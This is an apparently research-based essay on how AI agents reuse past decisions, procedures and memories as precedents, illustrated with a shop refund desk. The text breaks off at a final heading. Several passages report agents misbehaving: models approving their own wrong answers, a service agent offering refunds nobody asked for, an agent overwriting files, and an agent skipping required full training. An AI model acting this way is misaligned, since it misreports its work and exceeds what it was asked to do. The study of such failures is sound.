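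Sympathy was not a material difference under the law in this appeal, so GPT-4o avoided a spurious distinction that the judges seem to have acted on. Posner and Saran, however, regard the judges' freedom to depart from rules as a strength. They count GPT-4o's resemblance to students against it because experienced judges presumably decide better, an assumption the experiment can't test. The precedent was also weak, and judges may reasonably give a weak precedent little weight. In Norton and Rapoport's *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that if binding law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it".

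Later experiments support the finding about precedent better than the one about sympathy. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries and could barely detect an effect of precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions and no evidence that sympathy did.

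Models have continued to follow the rules closely. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by Posner. In a further experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply, human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and correctly.

As far as these accounts show, none of the experiments added a fact that would have justified distinguishing the precedent. The experiments show that models tend to follow legal authority, which is desirable when the authority is binding and the cases match. But Request A needs an agent that can stop following a precedent when the facts justify it. The reversed labels in the Steam case show that a model can also follow records that contradict its own policy.

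Models respond to advocacy as well as authority. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes a test of 20 model set-ups on appeals that had divided real judges. The researchers randomly assigned four other models to write the arguments for the two sides. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the model that judged. Suttle points out that nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to persuade. At a return desk, a customer who writes well could have an advantage on a close request. If the shop has a model argue its side against an unhelpful precedent, it should have the same model argue the customer's side too.

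### An order for the decision

These results suggest that an agent should form a view of the request and compare its facts with those of past cases before it sees the outcomes of those cases. Nobody has tested the full sequence below, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide several times from the policy alone | Yao and colleagues used four tries to identify close requests, but didn't test this as a safeguard |
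| 2. List the differences with the labels hidden | Models list differences perfectly from coded factors. Hiding labels reduced the influence of wrong ones, but the facts effect remains |
| 3. Write down what each possible label would imply | Untested |
| 4. Reveal the labels and set aside any that break a written rule | Partly tested. Re-deciding all retrieved cases missed its planned goal but did well in the unplanned analysis |
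| 5. Compare the answer with the one from step 1, and explain any change or ask a person | Untested |

Suppose the agent decides request A four times from the policy alone and gives a refund twice. The request is close, so the precedents may be useful. If all four answers had agreed, the agent could have stopped without consulting the precedents, but it might have missed useful help, since precedents helped DeepSeek on requests with fixed answers.

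The agent then lists the differences between the request and the earlier refund, with the outcome hidden. One difference is heavy use, which favours the shop and which the policy mentions. Requiring a policy clause for each difference is meant to limit the facts effect. In request B, the agent would set prompt reporting aside because no clause mentions it. The agent should also judge separately whether each difference is a significant distinction, because models seem to do worse with several at once.

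In the third step, the agent works out what the hidden label could show. The earlier customer had a stronger claim because the goods were not heavily used. A refusal by the shop would therefore count against A, while a refund would leave A open. Writing this down before the label appears makes it harder to treat a refund as decisive later.

The label is a refund, which breaks no rule. The precedent doesn't settle how to weigh the fault against the heavy use, so the agent still has to do that. If it gave a refund in half its tries without the precedent and now gives one in every try, it must explain why the wear doesn't matter here. Citing "similar past cases" is not enough, and if the agent has no better reason, it should pass the request to a member of staff. Posner took a similar view of close legal cases in the lecture, saying "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

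## Repeating a past course of action under changed conditions

Once the shop has decided to give a refund, its agent may repeat the steps from the first refund, which went to a card. Those steps depend on facts, such as how the first customer paid, that were irrelevant to whether she deserved a refund.

### What a stored procedure takes for granted

Steps from a past task suit a new one if the goal is the same, the relevant facts still hold and the agent can still perform the actions. The goal is different if the customer in request A wants a replacement instead of her money, and the payment steps would then be wrong even if they ran without error. The facts are different if she paid with a gift voucher or a clerk has already refunded her. The agent may also be unable to repeat the actions, for example because the shop has changed its payment system and the old command no longer works.

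According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, a reusable skill needs defined inputs, parameters, preconditions (facts that must hold for a step to work) and criteria for completion. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, reports that hardly any system rechecks a stored procedure when reusing it.

This can go wrong even when a person is involved, as in an incident in Amazon's retail business. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames its own systems for letting one person's error spread so far. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document had at first named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting about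 them. On either account, neither the tool nor the engineer detected the outdated information in time.

### Outdated commands in a household simulator

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* measures how much outdated commands can harm an agent's performance. Its agents attempted 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulation in which Ferraz and colleagues' agent gained so much from past runs. For each task, a program retrieved ten records from a pool of 252 successful runs. The records came from an earlier research project and used its action format, which differed in places from the current one. The table shows the share of tasks that two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model completed.

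| Past runs in the prompt | Average length in tokens | 14B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Full runs | 15,401 | 20.1% | 69.4% |
| Full runs, cut to fit a limit | 2,004 | 23.1% | 80.6% |
| Full runs, commands updated | 15,342 | 82.1% | 88.1% |

The full runs cost the smaller model 52 percentage points. Length might have been to blame, since 15,000 tokens of old material could bury the task at hand, but cutting the records to about 2,000 tokens recovered only 3 points. Updating the commands recovered 62 points and left the length almost unchanged, although it meant rewriting just 19 of 877 lines. For the larger model, cutting recovered 11 points and updating recovered 19, so length may have been part of its problem. (Cutting the records also removes some of the outdated commands, so the two explanations overlap.)

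After an outdated command failed, the smaller model mostly didn't switch to the current one, perhaps because the ten successful examples in its prompt still showed the old form. A newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, had the same problem. With the same kind of records, it completed 59.7% of tasks, down from 78.4% without them. It failed 38 tasks that it completed without the records, but the records also helped it complete 13 that it otherwise failed.

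The researchers' own method, MATE, removes old instructions from the records, pairs each action with what the agent saw before and after it, and uses a fixed table to rewrite outdated commands. It reached 81.3% and 93.3% with about a tenth of the tokens. Without the rewriting step, the smaller model scored 51.5%.

A change of command format is about the simplest difference two tasks can have. Each outdated command had one correct replacement, so someone who knew both formats could list the pairs in advance. MATE leaves any command that isn't in its table unchanged, and it doesn't check whether the old plan suits the new task. It could handle a payment system that had renamed its refund command, but not a refund to a customer who paid by voucher, which needs a different step. Most of the recovery also consisted of undoing harm. With every command updated, the full runs raised the 72B model's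 score from 87.3% to 88.1%, or one more task out of 134.

### When old steps help or do no harm

Recently collected runs helped the agent without any rewriting. On ALFWorld, these full runs raised the 14B model's score from 72.4% to 79.9%, compared with 76.9% for MATE's shortened version. On the science tasks of ScienceWorld, they raised the same model's score from 25.5% to 38.3%. On TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning within a budget, the 72B model's score rose from 0.3% to 11.3% with full runs and to 6.4% with MATE. Choices about transport, hotels and meals all draw on the same budget, and a shortened record may lose the connections between them.

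Reusing experience in a different environment gives mixed results. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), memory from other environments improved agents' success on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real software, but reduced it on AppWorld, which tests tasks in everyday apps. The study doesn't identify what caused either change.

A procedure can also be wrong for the task and cause no error. Cao (2026), in *Procedural Memory Under Change*, gave a small model a stored shopping procedure, which was to find the cheapest item in each category and add up the prices. In one new task, the cheapest almonds and rice crackers cost \$4 each, or \$8 together. Another pair cost \$6 each but came with a \$5 discount, for a total of \$7. The model chose the \$7 pair every time, with or without the old procedure. Cao ran 32 trials covering several kinds of mismatch, and none produced the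 error that following the old procedure would have caused.

These were single runs of one 8-billion-parameter model, so they can't show that such errors are rare. In one task from an earlier pilot, the model overpaid when it had a stored procedure but not when it had none. But in the later trials, each prompt was short and stated everything the model needed, including the discount. Cao suggests next testing cases where the current evidence is harder to find. At the return desk, an agent is more likely to notice a voucher payment if the order page states it than if the agent must open the payment record to find it.

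Cao also distinguishes mismatches from errors, and errors in general from errors caused by the memory. If the agent sends money to the wrong place, someone has to rerun the case without the stored procedure to find out whether the procedure caused the error.

### A control that reverses from one level to the next

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies an agent that writes its own procedures for playing a set of games with no instructions. Each game has several levels, and a strategy that clears one can fail on the next. The agent keeps what it learns in Python scripts and notes, so the researchers could read what it carried from one level to the next.

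In one game, an action brings two markers together on level 4. The control reverses on level 5 and again on level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the direction from level 4 into level 5. Checking the direction against level 4 could not have exposed the mistake, because the direction was correct on that level.

Two of the runs then rewrote their scripts to take the direction as a *parameter*, a value that must be supplied each time the script runs. On level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third run corrected the value but left it fixed in the script, so it was wrong again on level 6. Such a correction updates the record but doesn't show that the value varies.

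This evidence comes from three runs of one game, and the mistake can't have done much harm, since the third run cleared all 183 levels and had the best score of the seven runs in the study. It is also easy to try both directions in a game, whereas a shop can't send a refund to two places to see which is right, so it has to look up the payment method first.

A parameter can also hide an old value in its default. In another game, an agent using a Qwen model wrote a movement function whose step-size parameter defaulted to 2. On the next level, the agent replaced it with a table of fixed distances. A payment procedure shouldn't have such a default, because an agent that forgot to look up the payment method would send the money to a card without any warning.

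The agent in these games abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. When it rewrote one instead, it tended to keep the general rules and replace the details of the old level. Wu and colleagues point out that it could safely discard scripts because a separate log preserved every action and observation. A return desk with complete records could likewise have its agent write new steps for an unusual payment, using the old steps only as evidence of how the system works.

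### Habits carried over from other coding tasks

In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested less closely related experience by giving agents on each of six coding benchmarks memories from different benchmarks. General lessons raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 52.3% to 56.0% (from 257 to 275 of 491 tasks). DeepSeek V3.2 gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Coder gained 1.8. These scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On single attempts, GPT-5-mini gained only 1.9 points.

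Full records of past commands helped less, adding 1.1 points on average. They also lowered the score on two benchmarks, from 31.5% to 27.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 and from 66.7% to 58.3% on MLGym-Bench, where the drop amounts to one task out of 12.

Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it, and found three kinds of harm. They don't report how often each occurred.

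A **misleading anchor** is a memory that superficially resembles the current task and leads the agent to make false assumptions. In one case, the agent had to complete an existing C++ program that converts ages into years on other planets. It retrieved a procedure for writing a single new file in R, followed it, and overwrote the C++ files without checking how they were organised.

An agent gains **false confidence** when it relies on a superficial check that it associates with success. It sees the check pass and stops, although the task has stricter criteria. At the return desk, a "refund submitted" message might have been enough for card payments, but vouchers need a second confirmation.

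The remaining harm is **best practice applied where it doesn't fit**, when a familiar way of working overrides the new task's requirements. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 publicly shared sets of instructions for coding agents, which often include templates. One task told the agent to put four files in a folder called "ci". Without the shared instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so and passed all 16 checks. With them, it used the folder named in a template instead and failed 14 of the 16 checks, mostly because the files were in the wrong place.

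Such failures were uncommon. Although each task was written to suit the instructions it tested, 92 of the 98 sets of instructions had no statistically detectable effect, and the average share of checks passed rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%. The six detectable effects need some caution, because 98 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five by chance. The largest gain and the largest loss, both about 17 points, are more convincing because each went in the same direction with all four combinations of model and agent software. The gain came from instructions that led the agent to use a standard software library, which it otherwise left out half the time.

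General lessons don't tie an agent to a particular folder or language, but the agent can misread them. Another agent in Kim and colleagues' study was supposed to improve a program that learns to navigate mazes. It retrieved advice to check that all necessary files exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment, and used it to justify a short trial run instead of the full training.

### Turning old steps into new ones

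These results support reusing a procedure in four steps: stating its preconditions, checking whether they still hold, replacing old constants with values to look up, and then acting. For the first customer's refund, the shop could write the steps as follows.

| Old step | What must hold now | Value to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Open a return for order 1043 | The customer wants her money back and hasn't had it already | Order number |
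| Refund $60 | The decision covers the full price | Amount paid |
| Send it to her card | She paid by card, and the card is still valid | Payment method and details |

The middle column should contain only facts that the steps depend on. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in written procedures for software work. A change to a version number in a comment can be harmless, while a change to the same number in a list of required packages can break the procedure. A monitor that tested every such value raised false alarms in 40% of the cases where nothing important had changed, in effect making spurious distinctions between the past and the present. The paper's own monitor first checks whether the procedure relies on a value, and it raised no false alarms in 599 such cases.

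The method misses many changes, however. It caught 76% of known changes with the best language model and 24% with the weakest. Of 49 real procedures, 22 contained an outdated assumption, and the method flagged 12 of those. It also helped with repairs. A model told only that a procedure was out of date fixed it 10% of the time, while one told which assumption had failed fixed it 78% of the time. A model given a plain description of the change succeeded 60% of the time, which isn't reliably different from 78%. The return desk's agent should therefore report "the card has expired", not just "the refund failed".

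Preconditions can change while the agent is working, so it needs to check some of them just before each step. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns a successful run into a small program with a check on the screen at every step. If a check fails, the program stops and hands the task back to the full agent. Without these checks, the system completed an average of two-thirds of a task fewer out of 15 in three paired runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Li notes that the screens in these short tests rarely differed from what the program checked for. Testing each program before storing it made a bigger difference, but that concerns what to record.

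The checks also have to test whether each step did what it was meant to do. One of PreAct's programs, which adds a person to a phone's contacts, types the first name and then checks that the last-name field is visible. That field could be visible even if the first name wasn't entered. Li reports that a program for this task once ran to the end without saving a contact. For a refund, the agent should check that the amount and destination on the screen match the values it looked up, not merely that a "confirm" button has appeared.

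Replacing the constants is easiest when a program can do it by rule, as MATE does with commands and PreAct does with names and phone numbers. Asking a model to rewrite the whole memory in advance is less promising. When Kim and colleagues tried this, they averaged 60.8% across three benchmarks, compared with 63.0% with unedited memories and 58.4% with no memories. They suggest that it is hard to predict at the start what an agent will need in a task with many steps. For example, an agent can look up a payment method before it begins, but it may not learn that the card has expired until it reaches the payment page.

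An agent needs to take the most care when its actions can't be undone. PreAct tests a new program by running it again from a clean start, which would pay a real customer twice if the program issued refunds. Li suggests a trial run in a sandbox, a check that only reads the final state, or a transaction that the system can reverse. If the return desk's agent loses its connection just after sending a refund, it should first check whether the money went out. Repeating all the steps that worked for the first customer could refund this one twice.

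## Recording new decisions without spreading old mistakes

A shop that pays one refund by mistake loses the price of one item. If its agent records that refund as a precedent, the mistake can affect every similar request that follows.

### How one oversight becomes three precedents

Suppose the agent refunds request A without considering the heavy use, and the program files the customer's message with the outcome. The record now mentions the heavy use, although the agent ignored it. Two more customers, C and D, then write in.

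| Request | Facts | Closest record | Relevant difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fault, prompt report, late, heavy use | The original refund | Heavy use, which the agent misses | Refund |
| C | Fault, prompt report, late, heavy use | A | None | Refund |
| D | Fault, late, heavy use | A and C | No prompt report | Refund |

The agent missed a distinction only once. With request C, it could compare the facts perfectly and still find nothing to distinguish, because both the precedent and the request now involve heavy use. The result model and the reason model would both require the refund in C, and the reason model would also require it in D. The case base would then hold three refunds on heavily used goods, which looks like a settled practice, though nobody has weighed wear against a fault. An agent that counted precedents would treat the results of one oversight as three separate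 decisions in favor of a refund.

Researchers have described similar drift in customer service. Xie and colleagues list a risk they call "refund case overgeneralization", in which an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who signed for their goods. In an example from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a service agent with a memory of past actions and feedback offers refunds nobody requested.

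### Storing everything or choosing what to store

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how much the choice of records matters. One of the three agents writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another plans a car's path over the next few seconds, and the third identifies attacks in network traffic. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents started with 100 or 180 examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks in sequence, retrieving one to four past cases for each.

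The researchers compared four memory policies. In the first, the memory stayed fixed. In the second, the agent stored every result. Under coarse selection, a language model judged which results to keep, except for the health-records agent, where the only check was the agent's own signal that it had finished. Under strict selection, the agent kept only results that matched the correct answer or, for driving, came close enough to it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed successfully.

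| Policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Store everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Coarse selection | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict selection | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was the worst policy for all three agents, but by very different amounts. The network agent got three fewer tasks right out of 1,200. The health-records agent got only 13% of its tasks right under this policy, so about 87% of the records it added were wrong. A return desk that decides nine requests in ten correctly would accumulate errors much more slowly.

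With coarse selection, the health-records agent did far better than with a fixed memory, while the driving agent did worse. The health-records agent did better even though more than half of its new records must have been wrong, since it stored about 1,780 results and got only about 750 tasks right.

Xiong and colleagues call strict selection "human evaluation," but they simulated the reviewer by comparing each result with the correct answer, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The last row therefore shows what a nearly perfect reviewer could achieve, and a shop should expect worse results.

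### Experience following and error propagation

Xiong and colleagues measured *experience following* by giving each task one score for how closely its input resembled the retrieved input and another for how closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. For the health-records agent, they compared questions by embedding similarity and compared programs with a tool for detecting copied code. As the memories grew, the running averages of the two scores rose together.

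This correlation is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions tend to have similar correct answers, so an agent that solved every task from scratch would produce much the same correlation.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the stored outputs had been hurting it. When the agent stored everything or used coarse selection, the performance gap between the original and corrected outputs widened over time. This is *error propagation*, in which a stored error influences a new result and the program stores that result for later tasks. Under strict selection, the gap gradually closed.

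Some records also do harm through *misaligned experience replay*, in which a record's input resembles the new task but its output gives the agent little useful guidance. For example, the return desk might have refunded worn goods only because the shop's support line had told the customer to keep using them. The record of that refund would match many requests about worn goods but help with few of them.

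### Deleting records by past usefulness

One remedy is to delete records that tend to precede failures. Let $n_i$ be the number of times the agent has retrieved record $i$, and let $u_m$ be the score of the $m$-th task that used it. Xiong and colleagues delete the record when

$$n_i \ge 5 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{m=1}^{n_i} u_m \le \beta$$

For the health-records agent under strict scoring, $\beta$ was 0.7, so a record was removed if the agent had retrieved it at least five times and succeeded in no more than 70% of those tasks.

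With strict scoring, deletion raised success from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records, from 50.9% to 51.8% for driving, and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks. With coarse scoring, it lowered success from 60.7% to 53.1% for network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% for driving, evidently because unreliable scores caused good records to be deleted too.

Deleting records that the agent rarely retrieves is safer but does less. It cut the health-records memory from 1,012 records to 302 under strict selection and left success almost unchanged.

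Neither method suits precedents well, because a case that is a poor example to copy can still be useful for comparison. The shop's refusal to refund the worn kettle may often come up in requests where it doesn't apply, or rarely come up at all. Either method could delete it, even though it is the only record of staff refusing a refund because of wear.

### Checking a decision before it becomes a precedent

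When there is no answer key, the obvious reviewer is another language model. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had models grade their own answers to factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%.

Asking other models to grade Haiku's answers didn't help much. The best of three GPT-5.4 models gave scores that correlated only 0.29 with the truth, and it tended to overrate the same answers that Haiku did. Averaging the three models' scores didn't fix this. A checker that looked up outside evidence reached a correlation of 0.76, and its mistakes were almost unrelated to Haiku's.

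So the information a checker has seems to matter more than how capable it is. A second model that reads only "faulty switch, returned late" can't detect the wear, but a warehouse inspection report would reveal it. A shop could also have staff review a small sample of decisions. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) simulates an expert who judges ten early tasks, which is a realistic workload for a person.

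Some evidence favors doing these reviews early. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated agents that keep adding their own conclusions to a memory and never delete any. In most runs, the memory ended up with either very few false records or almost only false ones. The timing of corrections mattered more than their number. This result may not carry over to a real case base, because the worlds were synthetic and records were retrieved at random. Switching to retrieval by embedding similarity changed the share of runs that ended up full of false records by 50 percentage points.

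Chen and colleagues also tried admitting only records consistent with the existing ones, but this helped false records once they were the majority. After request D, the same rule at the return desk could reject a well-reasoned refusal for conflicting with three careless refunds.

### General rules that come back after deletion

An agent may also draw a general rule from its cases, such as "refund faulty goods, however worn". Suppose it applies this rule to ten requests before a manager deletes the rule. The ten refunds are still on file, and the agent may draw the same rule from them the next time it looks for lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*.

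A faulty rule can also come from a correct result. Song and colleagues describe a task that asked which repositories with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to. The correct answer was "N/A". The program that wrote the lesson had access to this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold, without explaining how to check. Three related tasks retrieved this lesson, and each failed all eight attempts, although matching repositories existed. A later version's lesson explained how to sort the repositories and verify the counts, and the same tasks then succeeded every time. (The later version also filtered out lucky successes, so the hidden answer may not explain the whole improvement.)

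Bad luck can have a similar effect. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had 11 models write a lesson after the more reliable of two tools failed by chance. With that lesson in memory, they chose the less reliable tool next time in 11.6% of runs, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant note. The effect varied widely between models and was small or undetectable in the Claude and GPT models. The average fell to 3.1% when the model writing the lesson was told it could recommend no change and was given the same instruction after success and failure. For a return desk, this means a customer's later complaint doesn't by itself show that a refusal was wrong.

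### Keeping the records and discarding the rules

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps a record of each attempt and its outcome but never stores general guidance. For each new task, the agent either reads similar records or has a model draw guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, outline a plan, or warn against past mistakes. A selector chooses among these options based on how well each did on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. The program discards the guidance after the task.

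The researchers tested this with three models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, an online shopping benchmark. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed after ten rounds of learning.

| Model and benchmark | Records only | Stored guidance only | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | **54.7** |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | **46.3** |
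| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | **30.6** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | **96.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | **54.0** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | **52.6** |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | **97.3** |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | **53.3** |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7 | 46.7 | **56.3** | 54.1 |

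Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for records alone. On ScienceWorld with Gemma, it came second to storing both records and guidance, though its results there varied a lot between runs. On ALFWorld with Gemma, it scored slightly below the 98.0% achieved by Reflexion, an older method that stores the agent's comments on its failures.

A more direct test changed only whether the program kept the guidance after use. Keeping it lowered Llama's score on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7% and Qwen's from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models also did worse on WebShop.

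These results support discarding guidance, but they don't show that errors in stored guidance lead to errors in new guidance. All the harm could come from agents repeatedly retrieving the same guidance. To test whether bad rules lead to more bad rules, Wang and colleagues flagged any rule whose users succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents working without it. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from attempts that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But task difficulty could produce the same pattern if agents tend to retrieve certain rules for hard tasks, which they would fail whatever the rules said. The paper gives no group sizes and describes the evidence only as an association.

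A further test suggests that discarding all guidance can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen completed 23% without supplied rules, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately faulty ones. Useful rules therefore added about five completed tasks, while faulty ones removed about one. A team that can reliably check rules might do well to keep some. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a compromise in which stored lessons link to the records behind them, so the agent can check whether a lesson fits the new task.

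Anti-Persistence wouldn't fix the return desk's case base. It would discard the rule "refund faulty goods, however worn" but keep the refunds in A, C and D, so the agent could infer the rule from them again. The shop also has to correct the records.

### What a case record should contain

The legal tests show what a record must contain so that later cases can be distinguished from it. A useful record for request A might look like this.

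| Item | Entry for request A | What the entry makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for the customer | Fault, reported the same day | The result model can check whether a new customer has every strength this one had |
| Facts for the shop | 12 days late, used daily for a year | Both models can detect a new point in the shop's favour |
| Outcome | Refund | Every test needs this |
| Reason | The fault outweighed the lateness; nobody weighed the wear | The reason model, Raz's narrowing of rules and Lamond's balance of reasons |
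| Policy version | March 2026 | A check that the same standard still applies |
| Review | None | A judgment of how much weight the decision deserves |
| Precedents used | The original refund | Finding this decision if the shop withdraws that precedent |

If the record contained only the rule "refund faulty goods" and the outcome, the agent could apply the serious-rule test but none of the others. Raz's test also requires the facts of the earlier case, because the agent must check that a narrower rule would still justify the old result.

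Each fact needs three possible values: present, absent and not checked. If the original record doesn't mention wear and a program records it as "absent", the program will find a distinction in request A that may not exist. If it records "not checked", the agent has a reason to look for the old inspection report or ask someone.

The note that nobody weighed the wear prevents a different mistake. Without it, the reason model would rank the fault above heavy use, and C and D would follow. An agent can't note a fact it has overlooked, so the program should list any fact in the file that the stated reason doesn't address.

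The policy version matters because a refund made before the shop adopted its rule on heavy use is not evidence of how staff apply that rule. *MemShift* (2026) recommends storing the version of any definition that a derived record depends on, and notes that three existing agent memory formats store where information came from but not the definition's version.

The review entry should state who checked the decision and what evidence they used. "Approved by a second model" and "approved by a clerk who inspected the goods" deserve very different weight when a precedent is only advisory.

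### Withdrawing a precedent and the decisions that relied on it

Courts remove a bad precedent by *overruling* it. Unlike distinguishing, overruling means declaring the old decision wrong, so later courts no longer have to follow it. The people in the old case normally keep the result they got. A shop can likewise withdraw A as a precedent and let the customer keep her money. Staff should decide when to withdraw a precedent, because an agent that could withdraw any precedent it disagreed with would lose the benefit of having them.

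Marking A as withdrawn may not stop the agent from using it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) stored a revoked policy and its replacement in five memory systems. Two returned the revoked policy above the new one, although one did so only after the researchers switched off its default filter. Agents using these two systems saw only the text of the two policies, with nothing to show which was current, and took the action that the new policy prohibited in 43.1% of trials. Instructing the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered the figure to 37.2%. Filtering out revoked records before the agents saw them lowered it to zero.

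The filter works only if the system has recorded the withdrawal. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policy change as ordinary text, three of the five systems never marked the old policy as revoked, and the other two did so in four and six of the nine scenarios. A shop should therefore explicitly mark a withdrawn precedent as revoked.

Withdrawing A also leaves its influence on other records in place. C's record still ranks the fault above heavy use, so the reason model would require the refund in D even without A. In law, later judgments cite the cases they rely on, so lawyers can trace the effects of overruling one. An agent's program has to save these links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends logging each retrieved record along with the actions and later memories it influenced.

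*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that follows such links. In the paper's example, an agent stores the belief that order 841 qualifies for a refund, which later turns out to be wrong. MemTX withdraws the belief and any beliefs derived from it, sets aside summaries that used it until the system can rebuild them, and flags any refund already paid as irreversible. *PACMI* (2026) uses a similar graph of links to find which memories and decisions new evidence affects.

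In 24 simulated refund episodes, agents with MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever of five models they used. The researchers designed these tests around the failures that MemTX targets, so a shop would probably see worse results. MemTX failed whenever an agent copied private information into a shared summary, because the agent hadn't recorded its source. *Always-On Agents* notes that summaries can also destroy the links that a later withdrawal would need to follow.

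Without links, someone has to search for every copy of the mistake. This can work in a small memory. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), an agent's notes included the false belief that it had to throw blocks onto a tower instead of placing them. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

The shop shouldn't automatically delete C and D along with A, because a decision that relied on a bad precedent may still be right. Staff should decide C again without A, then D without A or the old version of C. Suppose the shop's support line told customer C to keep using the machine. The refund in C can then stay on file with that instruction as its reason. But it would no longer support a refund for customer D, who wasn't given that instruction.

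## Testing an agent for failures to distinguish

A shop can find out how often its agent follows a precedent that doesn't fit by giving it requests that differ from a known precedent in one chosen fact, and checking whether the answer changes when it should. Correcting the shop's records doesn't show how often this happens. Neither do complaints, because a customer who gets a refund she wasn't due has no reason to write in.

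### Building the variants

The team starts with precedents it still trusts and writes several close variants of each. The changed fact should alter the outcome in half of the variants and leave it the same in the rest. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar idea to language models. Four variants of the shop's original refund might look like this.

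| Changed fact | Right outcome | Why it is in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The customer broke the goods by dropping them | Refuse | The reason for the old refund is gone |
| The shop has already sent a free replacement | Refuse | A new fact counts against the customer |
| The goods are a lamp instead of a toaster | Refund | The difference is irrelevant |
| The return is late by fewer days | Refund | The difference is relevant but helps the customer |

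The last kind is easy to forget, but without it an agent could pass by departing from the precedent whenever a relevant fact changes, regardless of which side the change favours.

Three precautions keep the test fair. The two halves should be equally noticeable, or the agent can do well by reacting to whatever stands out. The precedents should include refusals as well as refunds, because if they were all refunds, an agent that refuses everybody would never miss a distinction. The case base must not change during the test, because if the agent files each answer, it will have nine near-copies in memory by the tenth variant.

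It also helps to run the test twice, once with the precedent in the prompt and once with the agent searching for it. An error that appears only when the agent searches probably comes from retrieval, not from comparing the cases.

### Who settles the right outcomes

People who know the policy should decide each variant without seeing the agent's answers or the writer's intended answer. Yao and colleagues gave their annotators the items in random order, and the annotators answered independently before agreeing on a final label. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a study of agents with outdated memories, used a weaker check, in which the researchers read all 300 of their own scenarios to confirm that each had one clearly right action.

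The team also has to choose beforehand whether to judge the agent by the reason model or the result model. If a variant removes the prompt report, as in request B, a refusal is an error under the reason model but not under the result model. The policy permits either outcome in request A, so that request belongs in the main test only if the staff independently reach the same answer.

### Two error rates

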